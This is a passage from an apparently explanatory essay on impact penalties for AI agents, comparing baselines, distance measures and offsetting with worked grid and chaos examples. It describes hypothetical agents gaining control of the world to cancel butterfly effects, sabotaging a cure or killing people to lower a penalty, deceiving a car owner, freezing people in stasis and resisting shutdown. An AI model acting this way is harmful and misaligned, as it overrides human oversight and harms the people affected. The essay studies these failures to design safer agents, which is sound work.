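Their best-known proposal has the nickname "twenty billion questions". Each possible world w gets a list of values, V_w, for a huge number of varied quantities. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same list count as the same world, and the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any list:

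R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Without this coarse-graining, the formula would be useless. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so every world would have probability zero under either X or ¬X. Nobody has to measure the billions of quantities, because they serve only to group the worlds, and the AI estimates the probabilities itself. Designers have to leave out quantities that directly reveal whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use, though the electricity use of the whole county may be acceptable. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the quantities. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to normal values, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control.

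For the ten coasts, the formula gives 0 for harmless cooling and 0.9 for the aimed storm. But the second figure shrinks as we add questions, even irrelevant ones. Suppose we add thirty yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the storm, each with even odds. Every coast now splits into about a billion separate lists of answers, and the largest difference for any one list falls to less than a billionth, so the agent can aim the hurricane with almost no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might work too. The total variation distance, which adds up the differences, stays at 0.9.

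Adding up has the opposite weakness. The AI's waste heat might predictably shift each of a billion independent quantities by a ten-thousandth of its usual spread. Nobody would notice or care about any of these shifts. Yet if each quantity follows a bell curve, the total variation distance between the two complete descriptions is about 0.89, nearly the same as for the hurricane strike. With billions of questions, a disaster can go undetected or trivial heating can count as one, depending on the distance used, so a designer has to choose the questions and the distance together.

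A second proposal measures how important it is to know whether the AI came on. It uses a large set U of utility functions, which are rules for scoring how good a world is, and a large set F of other facts about the world:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

The maximum is over every utility function u′ in U and every selection S of facts from F. A utility function that gives 1 point when coast 3 escapes the storm has an expected value of 0.9 with or without harmless cooling, and 0 when the AI aims the storm at coast 3. The thirty irrelevant questions no longer weaken the penalty. But F has to be coarse. If it contains measurements detailed enough to predict the storm, then for some selection S the AI's waste heat determines which coast the storm hits, just as the sneeze determined the hurricane for a forecaster who knew everything else. The maximum then occurs at that selection, and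 harmless cooling gets the full penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein also try to define low impact as being undetectable. They imagine an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no trace in any record. If someone with all of today's evidence could not tell whether this person had ever existed, then the person's impact was presumably very low. The corresponding penalty is

R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

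Here g is a future event, perhaps fifty years away, and b is background information from before the AI was turned on. P is the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would assign, and E′ is the real AI's estimate of the result.

In this formula the expectation is outside the difference again. This causes no problem if b is ordinary, limited information, because even the ideal reasoner can't predict the storm, and both probabilities stay near 0.1 for each coast. If b included the complete state of the atmosphere, the ideal reasoner would know the storm's exact path in each case. The real AI would know only that the two paths probably differ, so R would be high for harmless cooling. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the measure works only if the AI's influence gets lost so thoroughly that even the ideal reasoner can't detect it.

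They therefore offer a version that depends on how much evidence detection takes. Let gᵖ be a random sample containing a share p of all the data about the later world. Then

R = the smallest p for which E′[ P(gᵖ | X, b) / P(gᵖ | ¬X, b) ] > 10, or for which the inverse ratio passes 10

An AI that rebuilds the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample of the data is enough to detect it. Detecting an AI that changes little might take almost all the data. R as written is therefore larger for the AI that changes less, and subtracting it from the reward would penalise the wrong AI. A designer would have to penalise a low value of p instead.

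Their last suggestion compares only the general shape of the two distributions, such as their spread and number of peaks, without matching up worlds. A powerful AI pursuing a goal would probably make the future much less varied. But this comparison ignores what happens where. If 55% of storms hit an empty coast and 5% hit a crowded one, and the agent redirects the storms so that these percentages swap, the shape of the distribution stays the same.

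### Which features to compare

A probability comparison removes changes that the agent can't predict but keeps all the predictable ones, including those nobody cares about. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, and the AI might even do so to correct the orbits.

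Real planetary orbits are chaotic over such long periods, so no AI is likely to make this forecast, but the point holds for any change that is large, predictable and unimportant. Describing the world only by its large objects doesn't help, since planets are large. Naiff and Goel conclude that a designer must specify which features matter to people, and Arbital likewise calls the choice of variables value-laden. The penalty therefore still depends on some human values, as Filan expected.

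Naiff and Goel still expect choosing the features to be easier than describing human values in full, which is all that Krakovna asks of an impact penalty. A feature can be useful even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. The Moon's disappearance, for example, would be a warning sign because things people do care about would change as well. People may also agree about the size of a change when they disagree about its value. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a big event. Where people disagree about the size, the designer could cautiously use the highest estimate, but in a large enough group somebody will regard almost anything as a big change, and the penalty would then block ordinary work.

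A commenter on *Low impact* would rather have the AI learn which changes are important than have designers define them by hand, because learning has the better track record. Today's language models contain much information about what people care about, so this approach is more practical than it once was. Learning also makes the penalty depend on how well the AI has learned which changes are important.

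The alignment researcher John Wentworth has an argument that could reduce what designers need to specify. His example is a line of frictionless billiard balls. If the player's aim is slightly off, each collision multiplies the error in angle by roughly L/2R, where L is the distance between balls and R is their radius. With balls ten radii apart, the factor is 5, so an error of a millionth of a degree grows to more than a degree in nine collisions. Soon nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the total energy stays constant, so a forecaster who knows it at the start can still predict it after any number of collisions.

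A gas is a similar system with vastly more particles. Its energy, volume and number of molecules determine everything anyone can predict about it in the long run. Wentworth thinks that in most systems, chaos likewise erases nearly all information and leaves a short summary. He suggests that many human concepts refer to such summaries. If he's right, a comparison of long-run probabilities would need no list of features, because the agent's effects on everything outside the summary would disappear on their own.

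This would help against noise, but it wouldn't fix the orbit example, where the problem is a quantity that stays predictable for too long. It also applies only after chaos has had time to amplify small differences, and over the next few hours an agent can predict many details that are in nobody's summary. Some human concepts don't fit either. Historians call an old document's account of a forgotten event "accurate", even though its accuracy may make no difference to anything that anyone could now measure. Wentworth agrees that physical chaos can't account for every human concept and relies on a more general theory for the rest.

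We need experiments to find out how short these summaries are. A summary of a gas with 10²³ variables would still be too long to be useful if it left out only ten million of them. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* describes Wentworth's intuitions as good but the technical work on these ideas so far as unimpressive.

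## Comparing with the starting state or with a world where the agent never acted

After choosing features and a distance for comparing two worlds, the designer still has to choose which world to compare with. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, and the initial inaction baseline is a prediction of how the world would have turned out if the agent had never acted.

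### The sushi on the conveyor belt

Under the starting-state baseline, s′ₜ = s₀ at every step t, where s₀ is the state of the world when the agent starts. This works well if the agent is the only source of change. In a room with only a robot and a vase, the robot causes every difference from s₀.

Krakovna and colleagues used their conveyor-belt grid to show what goes wrong when other people are present. The belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, which it can reach in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to s₀, so a penalty for lost possibilities is lower if the agent removes the dish. Because both routes earn the same task reward, even a tiny β makes the agent knock the dish off the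 belt.

This is interference, and it would affect more than restaurants. People cook, build and move house, which changes the world from how it was when the agent was switched on. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline because few people want as much stagnation as it would bring.

Whether the agent interferes also depends on the deviation measure. Unreachability is 1 minus the discounted chance of getting back to the baseline state. If the agent can get back in ten steps and the discount factor is 0.99, unreachability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. If it can never get back, unreachability is 1. Relative reachability averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, and attainable utility averages the change in the agent's best expected score across a set of goals. In the sushi grid, relative reachability and attainable utility both led to interference. Unreachability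 did not, but the agent couldn't restore the exact starting state whatever it did, so the measure stayed at 1 and had no influence on the agent's choice.

### Holding the world still

In a chaotic world, no agent can restore the exact weather of the day it was switched on. The unreachability of the starting state is therefore 1 after every action, including the no-op, so the penalty is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

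A measure that gives partial credit for getting close can instead give the agent a reason to freeze a chaotic system once it is able to. Suppose the world contains a logistic map that starts at 0.75. The map sends 0.75 to itself, but a small error doubles at each step, so x soon wanders over the whole interval. Its average distance from 0.75 is then about 0.36. An agent that can't control the map has the same expected penalty, about 0.36β per step, whatever it does. If it learns to correct the small errors as they arise, it can keep x at 0.75 and avoid nearly all of the penalty.

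| Deviation measure | Effect of the starting-state baseline under chaos |
|---|---|
| Unreachability | Saturates at 1 for every action |
| Relative reachability, over exact states | Saturates, because states that belong to other histories are lost whatever the agent does |
| Relative reachability, over coarse states such as "sushi uneaten" | Favours preventing any change that closes off options |
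| Attainable utility | Favours preventing changes that alter what the agent could achieve |
| Distance between features | Favours holding the features at their starting values, once the agent is able to |

A commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to put them in stasis, since stasis is itself a large effect. That is a good reply if the baseline is a world in which people carry on with their lives, but it is much weaker if the penalty measures distance from the starting state, because a person who never moves again stays closer to that state than one who moves around as usual.

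### Two ways of never acting

The initial inaction baseline avoids the trouble with the sushi by letting the world run. Let N be the rule that moves the world forward one step when the agent takes the no-op. The baseline at time t is then

s′ₜ = Nᵗ(s₀)

which means applying N to the starting state t times. If chance plays a part, s′ₜ is a random quantity. The person eats the sushi in this world too, so the agent has nothing to gain from removing it.

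Krakovna and colleagues define inaction as the agent being present but always taking the no-op. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare with a world where the AI never came on. To give that event a probability, they suggest sending the switch-on signal along a wire through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The chance can be as small as the designer likes, because the comparison only uses the probabilities of later events given that the signal failed.

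The two definitions can give very different baselines. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. A baseline in which the agent then takes only no-ops probably includes a crash. If the agent had never been switched on, the human would presumably have kept driving.

But in the never-switched-on world, engineers who pressed the button and saw nothing happen would probably press it again, and the baseline would then contain the same AI a few minutes later. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could get the AI to disregard such second attempts. They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. This is meant to remove the effects of the AI's mere presence and leave only the effects of its decisions.

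### The vase that goes back on the belt

Both definitions have trouble with jobs meant to prevent something. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a vase toward the edge, where it will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase soon breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent can take the vase off, collect its points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

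Changing β doesn't help. Suppose the penalty is 0.2β for each step that the vase is off the belt, and 17 steps remain when the agent lifts it off. Saving the vase and keeping it safe gives 50 − 3.4β. Saving it and putting it back two steps later gives 50 − 0.4β, which is higher for every positive β. If β is above 125, the agent never lifts the vase off the belt.

Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to how designers write rewards. A designer rewards the event that marks the job as done, here lifting the vase, but not the consequence that made the job worth doing, an unbroken vase. The penalty then applies to that consequence, with no reward to counter it.

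One remedy is to reward the agent for every step the vase is intact. At 3 points a step, the agent keeps the vase safe as long as 0.2β is below 3. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

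Offsetting gets more dangerous with delay. Naiff and Goel point out that the initial inaction baseline pushes an agent to reverse its past effects without regard to the harm that the reversal does, and that other people may have made decisions based on those effects in the meantime. Suppose an agent builds a bridge, and a town grows up on the far bank over the next ten years. Demolishing the bridge would bring the river back to its baseline state and cut off the town. (Some offsetting is welcome, such as closing a door that one had to open.)

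### A gap that grows with time

So far the belt has moved the same way whatever the agent did. In a chaotic world, the agent's first action makes the world diverge more and more from the one where the agent never acted.

Suppose the agent changes the state of a logistic map by 10⁻¹⁰ on its first step and takes only the no-op afterwards. From about step 33 onwards, the gap from an untouched copy averages 0.41. The penalty from a realised comparison then averages about 0.41β at every later step, whatever the agent does next. If the agent makes a change a billion times larger at step 100, the average gap is still 0.41, so the larger change adds nothing to the average penalty.

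Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes a case where a robot has two vases in its path and has already broken one. The robot should still walk around the other, but a penalty that has reached its maximum gives it no reason to. In a chaotic world, crossing the room is enough to bring the penalty to its maximum, even if the agent breaks nothing.

Chaos also brings back interference, which the initial inaction baseline was supposed to avoid. In a real restaurant, the agent might delay a waiter by a second, and a different customer would get the sushi. The agent could offset this only by taking the dish from that customer and giving it to the one who would otherwise have had it. So the baseline that protected the diner in the quiet grid can now give the agent a reason to take the diner's food.

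More generally, the never-acted world contains no reactions to the agent, so the penalty covers whatever people do in response to the agent. The commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* saw this as an advantage. An agent that isn't penalized for people's reactions has an incentive to get people to cause large effects for it, and the initial inaction baseline removes that incentive. In a chaotic world, however, nearly everything people do later counts as a reaction to the agent, including whom they marry.

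### Yudkowsky's cancellation argument

In the comments under Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with a coarse-grained impact penalty would end up deploying nanotechnology (molecule-sized machines) on a massive scale. It would use the machines to cancel butterfly effects and force the world as close as possible to the path it would have taken without the AI. He added that giving some features more weight than others wouldn't help. In his view, a huge penalty over the whole world would obviously lead to an AI that exerts a great deal of power.

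Christiano replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing. Suppose its task reward is between 0 and 1, and doing nothing earns 0 with no penalty. The AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1, because doing nothing would be better. The designer needs a penalty that is at least 1 for any plan involving massive nanotechnology, but smaller than the task reward for at least one useful plan. Christiano thought this was feasible in narrow cases, for instance if the penalty covers only effects outside a well-insulated box during the next hour, but he doubted it could be done more generally.

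Yudkowsky answered that butterfly effects would spread from a sealed box too. An AI penalized this way would always pick the official null action and then pursue its goal through anything the definition of that action did not specify, such as the timing of its display.

The reply fits the setup in Armstrong's post quite well. There, a master AI's only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the disciple. A random event occasionally erases the code, and the penalty compares the world where this happens with the world where it doesn't. If the master writes nothing, the two worlds are the same and the penalty is 0. The master also can't cancel anything later, because it has no further actions, though it could write a disciple that does.

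The reply works less well under a realised comparison, which gives a lower penalty for holding the logistic map still than for leaving it alone after a nudge. Suppose, in round numbers, that d is 0.4 per step if the agent leaves the world alone after doing its job. If it controls the world instead, d is 1 during the 100 steps it takes to build the control system and 0.3 per step after that. Over 1,000 steps, the penalty is 400β for leaving the world alone and 100β + 270β = 370β for controlling it.

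| Plan | Total before the agent has acted | Remaining total after it has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (further) | 0 | −400β |
| Do the job, then leave the world alone | 1 − 400β | (job already done) |
| Build the control system, after the job if it isn't done | 1 − 370β | −370β |

Before the agent has acted, Christiano's point holds as long as β is above 1/370 (about 0.0027), and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers β to get some work done, the first plan that scores better than inaction includes the control system. At β = 0.0026, doing the job and then controlling the world scores about 0.04, while doing the job and stopping scores −0.04. No positive β makes the agent do the job without the control system, because adding control always raises the score by 30β.

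An agent that has already acted is in a worse position. This could happen if somebody added the penalty after the agent had started work, or if the agent's model of the world used to leave out the air. Doing nothing further now incurs a penalty of 400β, while building the control system incurs 370β, so the agent builds it at any positive β, even with no task left to do. Limiting the task reward no longer prevents this, because the agent is now acting to reduce its penalty. In Christiano's argument, doing nothing is safe because it incurs no penalty, but that holds only until the agent first affects the weather. Under the never-switched-on definition, doing nothing incurs a penalty even before the agent acts, because a running computer warms the air.

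Armstrong answered Yudkowsky by counting only the largest deviation on any measure at any moment. An AI that took over the world and then repaired it would still be penalized for the takeover. In the example, building the control system has a peak of 1 and leaving the world alone has a peak of 0.4, so the agent leaves the world alone. But once d has reached its maximum, even for a moment, nothing can raise the peak further, and the penalty no longer restrains the agent.

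### What a probability comparison repairs

Armstrong and Christiano both defended penalties that compare probabilities. When such a penalty uses the initial inaction baseline, the agent no longer has any reason to cancel effects it can't predict, and controlling the world now incurs the larger penalty.

The repair depends on when the agent forms its beliefs. Suppose an agent cooled a data centre last month and now sees a hurricane heading for coast 3 of ten. As far as it can tell, each coast would have had a 0.1 probability of being hit if the agent had never acted. The distance between that forecast and what it now knows is 0.9, and it can reduce this to 0 by rolling a ten-sided die and steering the storm to whichever coast comes up. To avoid this, the agent has to use the same information for both forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability measure does so, using information from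 before the AI was turned on. An agent that works for years would then have to keep judging its impact by what it knew at the start, or choose a whole policy at the start that covers everything it might learn.

Comparing probabilities helps the starting-state baseline much less. A snapshot assigns probability 1 to a single state. If x was between 0.3 and 0.4 when the agent was switched on, an uncontrolled map will later be in that range only about 7% of the time. The total variation distance is about 0.93 if the agent leaves the map alone and 0 if it holds x in that range, so the agent still has an incentive to freeze the world. A designer could replace the snapshot with the long-run statistics of the starting period. This would remove the weather from the penalty, but the agent would still have a reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because that event is easy to predict.

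The initial inaction baseline also penalizes foreseeable effects, even when they are the purpose of the job. Suppose an agent develops a cure for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year, and deaths fall to 2,000. Despite chaos, there would almost certainly be about 8,000 more deaths a year if the agent had never acted. An agent that has already collected its reward can therefore lower its penalty by sabotaging the cure or killing people in other ways.

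In a milder example from Filan, an AI paints a car pink. The owner notices and says so online, which changes many computers and many people's memories in ways that are hard to reverse. The AI could reduce these effects by tricking the owner into not seeing the new colour. Filan expects penalties based on either baseline to fail this test. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the mere news that an AI has done something might affect economic policy and the future of AI development. If the AI can predict such effects, they say, there may be no safe setting of the penalty weight.

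They suggest a way to exempt the result that people want from the penalty. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is never turned on, a random device chooses instead. A is an announcement, a year later, that the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty then compares two worlds where A happens, one with the AI and one without it, where the random choice was lucky. The owners get rich in both worlds, so the AI gains nothing by making them poor again.

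The same method could apply to the cure. If a laboratory has a thousand candidate compounds and would otherwise pick one at random, A could be the announcement that the chosen compound works. Deaths then fall in both worlds, so the agent has no incentive to offset the drop. But Armstrong and Levinstein want A to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI, so that a world with A is not too unusual. A cure that needs a molecule no laboratory would have tried doesn't meet this condition.

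## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent keeps incurring a penalty for an old action for as long as its results last. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this. It compares the state after the latest action with the state that the no-op would have produced at the same moment. If N again moves the world forward one step under the no-op, the baseline after the action at time t is

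s′ₜ₊₁ = N(sₜ)

The initial inaction baseline would use Nᵗ⁺¹(s₀) instead. When the comparison starts from sₜ, everything the agent did before time t is already part of both sides and cancels out.

### Why the vase stays off the belt

In the grid where a conveyor belt carries a vase toward the edge, the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Suppose again that d is 0.2 between a vase on the belt and a vase off it. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.2β when it lifts the vase, because the no-op would have left the vase on the belt. One step later, the no-op would leave the vase off the belt, so leaving it there adds no penalty, while putting it back adds another 0.2β. The agent therefore gets 50 − 0.2β if it leaves the vase off the belt and 50 − 0.4β if it offsets by putting the vase back, so it has no reason to offset at any positive β.

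In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with this baseline kept the vase safe under every deviation measure. Turner and colleagues got the same result in a similar grid, and the offsetting came back when they switched to the initial inaction baseline.

The stepwise baseline also helps with the cure and the pink car. Once the agent has released a cure, deaths fall if it does nothing more, so sabotaging the cure would add to the penalty. Once the car is pink, the owner will notice if the agent does nothing, so tricking the owner would be a deviation from the baseline. Turner and colleagues explain the difference between baselines by the assumptions about people behind each one. Under the stepwise baseline, people keep rearranging the world in response to the agent, and their responses count as part of the normal course of events.

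With this baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty even if the agent has already changed the weather. So Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that the AI can always choose to do nothing, holds at every step, not just before the first action.

### A vase dropped from a tower

Suppose an agent at the top of a tower drops a vase that takes four steps to reach the ground. After one step, the vase is just below the agent's hand, which is a small deviation from the baseline. From then on, the vase falls whether the agent acts or not. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

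Inaction rollouts solve this by predicting what follows from each of the two states if the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks in one rollout and not in the other, and the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go. In their paper on stepwise relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every later step k and give later steps less weight:

D = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ · d(Nᵏ(sₜ₊₁); Nᵏ(s′ₜ₊₁))

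The sum starts at k = 0, γ is the discount factor, and the weights add up to 1. They use this form for unreachability. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they average over each rollout before comparing. If γ is 0.99, the penalty for a vase that breaks after four steps and stays broken is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the penalty for one that breaks at once.

Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, step nine in their experiments. This is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that step.

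### How much of the penalty is noise

The two rollouts initially differ by only one action, but in a chaotic world they become effectively unrelated at the prediction horizon. If the weather is a logistic map and the action changes its state by 10⁻¹⁰, the horizon is about 33 steps away. Beyond it, the gap between the rollouts averages 0.41 whatever the action was.

The share of the weight that falls after step 33 is γ³³, which is about 72% with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 3% with 0.9. A permanent harm that begins 50 steps from now keeps γ⁵⁰ of its weight, which is about 61% with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.5% with 0.9. In the table, the weather gap is set to 0 before step 33 and 0.41 afterwards, and d is set to 0.2 for each harm. Penalties are multiples of β.

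| Discount factor | Penalty from the weather alone | Added by a harm from step 10 on | Added by a harm from step 50 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.001 |

The shorter horizon works well for the early harm, which now adds over five times as much to the penalty as the noise does. But the later harm now adds almost nothing, and its contribution has fallen from about 40% of the noise's to 8%. This happens to any harm that arrives after the horizon, because a lower discount factor reduces later weights more. Such a harm may still be easy to foresee, like that of a vase on a slow belt that will break at step 50 whatever the weather.

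Changing the length of a step doesn't help. If the weather becomes unpredictable after two weeks, a discount that gives harms four weeks away half weight still gives weather noise at two weeks a weight of √0.5, or 71%. A fixed cutoff is no better, since rollouts that stop at step 30 leave out nearly all the noise but also every harm that begins later. Naiff and Goel count choosing a long enough window among the main problems with this baseline, but designers also have a reason to choose a short one, because chaos adds noise to long rollouts.

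These figures assume that the harm adds to the noise. But unreachability is already at its maximum of 1 after step 33, so a harm at step 50 adds nothing to it at any discount factor.

### A new penalty at every step

Resetting the baseline removes the penalty for past butterfly effects, but every new action starts another pair of diverging rollouts. With a discount factor of 0.99, each action other than the no-op adds a penalty of about 0.29β for changing the weather, so the total depends mostly on how many of these actions the agent takes.

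This can reverse the choice the penalty was meant to produce. Suppose a robot can cross a room in six steps and break a vase, or in eight steps and avoid it. The penalty is 6 × 0.29β + 0.2β = 1.94β for the short route and 8 × 0.29β = 2.32β for the detour. Because the detour has the larger penalty, raising β gives the robot a stronger reason to break the vase.

Comparing probabilities avoids this, since an unpredictable nudge leaves the odds unchanged. It also suits the stepwise baseline particularly well, because both forecasts start from the same state and use the same information. An agent that sees a hurricane heading for coast 3 therefore has no reason to roll a die and redirect it. Lindner and colleagues recommended averaging over outside disturbances in this way, and in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did so.

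In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate an objection to averaging over chance. Suppose that one time in ten, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. But if it stopped every such visitor and broke the vase on one in nine of the other occasions, the overall probability of a broken vase would still be 10%, so a comparison of averages would miss the interference. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore prefer to compare futures with the same random seed, though they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

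The stepwise baseline removes much of this difficulty. When the agent sees the person stumbling toward the vase, it predicts that the vase will break if it does nothing, so stopping the person counts as a deviation. When nobody is there, it predicts that the vase will stay intact, so breaking it counts as a deviation. The agent doesn't need the seed, because its forecast already reflects what has happened so far. It can still make the swap if it has to act before it sees whether anyone is coming.

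### Subtracting the penalty of a harmless action

If every action gets about the same penalty for the weather, a designer could measure that penalty on a harmless reference action, such as lifting a finger, and subtract it. In the room with the vase, lifting a finger has a penalty of 0.29β and the step that breaks the vase has a penalty of 0.49β. After subtraction these become 0 and 0.2β, so the robot again has a reason to take the detour.

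Turner and colleagues allow a similar correction, dividing by the penalty of "some mild action", but they do so to make the penalty independent of the scale of the rewards. Division doesn't remove the noise. Each harmless step now has a penalty of β, and the step that breaks the vase has about 1.7β, so the short route still has the lower total. The ratio can also become enormous when there is little noise, because the mild action then has almost no effect.

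Armstrong and Levinstein use a different kind of reference. They measure how important it is to know that the AI was turned on, and they suggest comparing this with the importance of knowing other ordinary facts.

Subtraction assumes that the reference action is harmless in every state. Lifting a finger, for example, does harm if the finger is holding down a safety catch. The amount subtracted would then be large, so the agent could do other damage without a penalty. An agent that planned ahead might even connect the reference action to something destructive to avoid penalties.

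Subtracting the penalty due to noise also assumes that harm raises the penalty above that level. When a storm could hit any of ten coasts, a realised comparison gives a penalty of 0.9 both for harmless cooling and for aiming the storm. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0 for both, so the agent can work again, but it can also aim the storm at a coast without penalty.

Estimating the correction also takes many simulations. At any one step beyond the horizon, the gap between two rollouts has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. A difference of 0.2 would be undetectable in a single pair of rollouts but clear in an average over a few hundred.

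### The open door and the red light

The stepwise baseline also has a problem that doesn't depend on chaos. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline that removes all offsetting also removes the offsetting people want.

In one example, the agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the inaction rollout predicts a broken vase, because an agent that does nothing more won't close the door. The agent incurs that penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a deviation and is penalized too. With d = 0.2 for the vase, the total penalty is 0.2β for leaving the door open and 0.4β for closing it.

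In effect, the stepwise baseline adds up every change the agent makes to the forecast, including changes that undo earlier ones. The initial inaction baseline measures only how far the world is from where it would have been if the agent had never acted, so an agent using this baseline will close the door but will also put the vase back on the belt.

The other example is a car on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. If the agent accelerates and then does nothing, the car keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian. Suppose the trip earns 10 points and hitting the pedestrian has d = 1. Accelerating then incurs a penalty of β for the forecast collision, and braking reverses that forecast and incurs another β. Running the light gives 10 − β, stopping gives 10 − 2β, and staying at home gives 0. Running the light always scores higher than stopping, so no β makes the agent stop.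 It hits the pedestrian if β is below 10 and never sets off if β is above 10.

Stuart Armstrong commented that this case shows why a penalty has to account for meaning to some degree, since killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure should distinguish between those effects, while the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon.

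Filan gives a similar example with higher stakes. An AI has built most of a nuclear power plant but hasn't added the safety features. If it does nothing more, the plant will soon start running and release dangerous radiation. The stepwise baseline treats that release as the default, so the AI is penalized for adding the safety features. An agent that planned ahead could avoid the problem by building the safety features first. That doesn't help an agent that discovers the danger halfway through, or one that has to open a door before it can close it.

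### Allowing useful offsetting

Krakovna mainly proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues' objections to such rewards still apply, and chaos still makes the actual world diverge increasingly from the one in which the agent never acted.

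If a designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its points, the comparison starts again from a world with the vase off the belt, so putting it back gains nothing. An agent going to the store earns no reward until it arrives, so the baseline is still a house with an intact vase, and the agent closes the door. This works only if rewards are rare and given for actually completing a task. A small reward for getting through the door would restart the baseline before the agent had closed it.

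Restarting also limits the noise. If the agent earns a reward every 20 steps, a nudge of 10⁻¹⁰ grows only to about 10⁻⁴ before the next restart. But catching delayed harm still requires inaction rollouts at each restart, and these run past the prediction horizon as before.

Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed window of its next τ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for τ steps. This gives it a reason to close a door it just opened, but not to demolish a bridge it built ten years ago. If τ is shorter than the prediction horizon, the comparison contains little weather noise. However, the agent can still offset the results of its task within the window, and the penalty doesn't count harm that arrives after it.

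Another option is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of inaction. Because this comparison covers the whole plan, the agent can open the door and close it again without a penalty for the broken vase. This method needs a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of the no-op. If the comparison extends beyond the horizon, it also has to use probabilities to avoid saturation.

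### When doing nothing causes a crash

All these methods need a sensible no-op. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the rollouts with and without the spill both soon end in a crash, so the spill adds little to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for the stepwise baseline, which assumes at every step that the agent then lets go of the wheel.

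A better default for the car would be to follow the road. An expert could write such a policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always possible. A driving policy also wouldn't work for a cooking robot. In a comment under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default in each state. The penalty would then depend on what that policy had learned to do.

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe. On this view, a bad default outcome doesn't count as a side effect because the agent didn't cause it. This is reasonable when an agent is standing in a room and someone else knocks over a vase, but less convincing when the agent is driving a car, since doing nothing is dangerous only because the agent has been driving.

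Inaction rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps therefore incurs a penalty for a bad fall, even if it plans to land safely. They suggest letting the rollout after the action follow the agent's actual policy. But if the baseline rollout still assumes inaction, this only moves the penalty to the landing, because doing nothing in mid-air leads to a bad fall and landing safely deviates from that baseline.

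### Changing what inaction leads to

The stepwise baseline depends on what the agent could do at each moment, which the agent can change. Armstrong argued that this makes the penalty time-inconsistent, meaning the agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices.

His example is a robot on a grid that earns its reward at a blue button. The penalty is the change in how well the robot could pursue another goal, reaching a red button. In a version with invented distances, the robot walks eight squares east past the red button, which is three squares south of the middle of its route. It starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three, and ends seven away. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best score for the red button rises from 0.9⁷ to 0.9³ and falls back, so the total penalty is 2 × (0.729 − 0.478)β, or about 0.50β.

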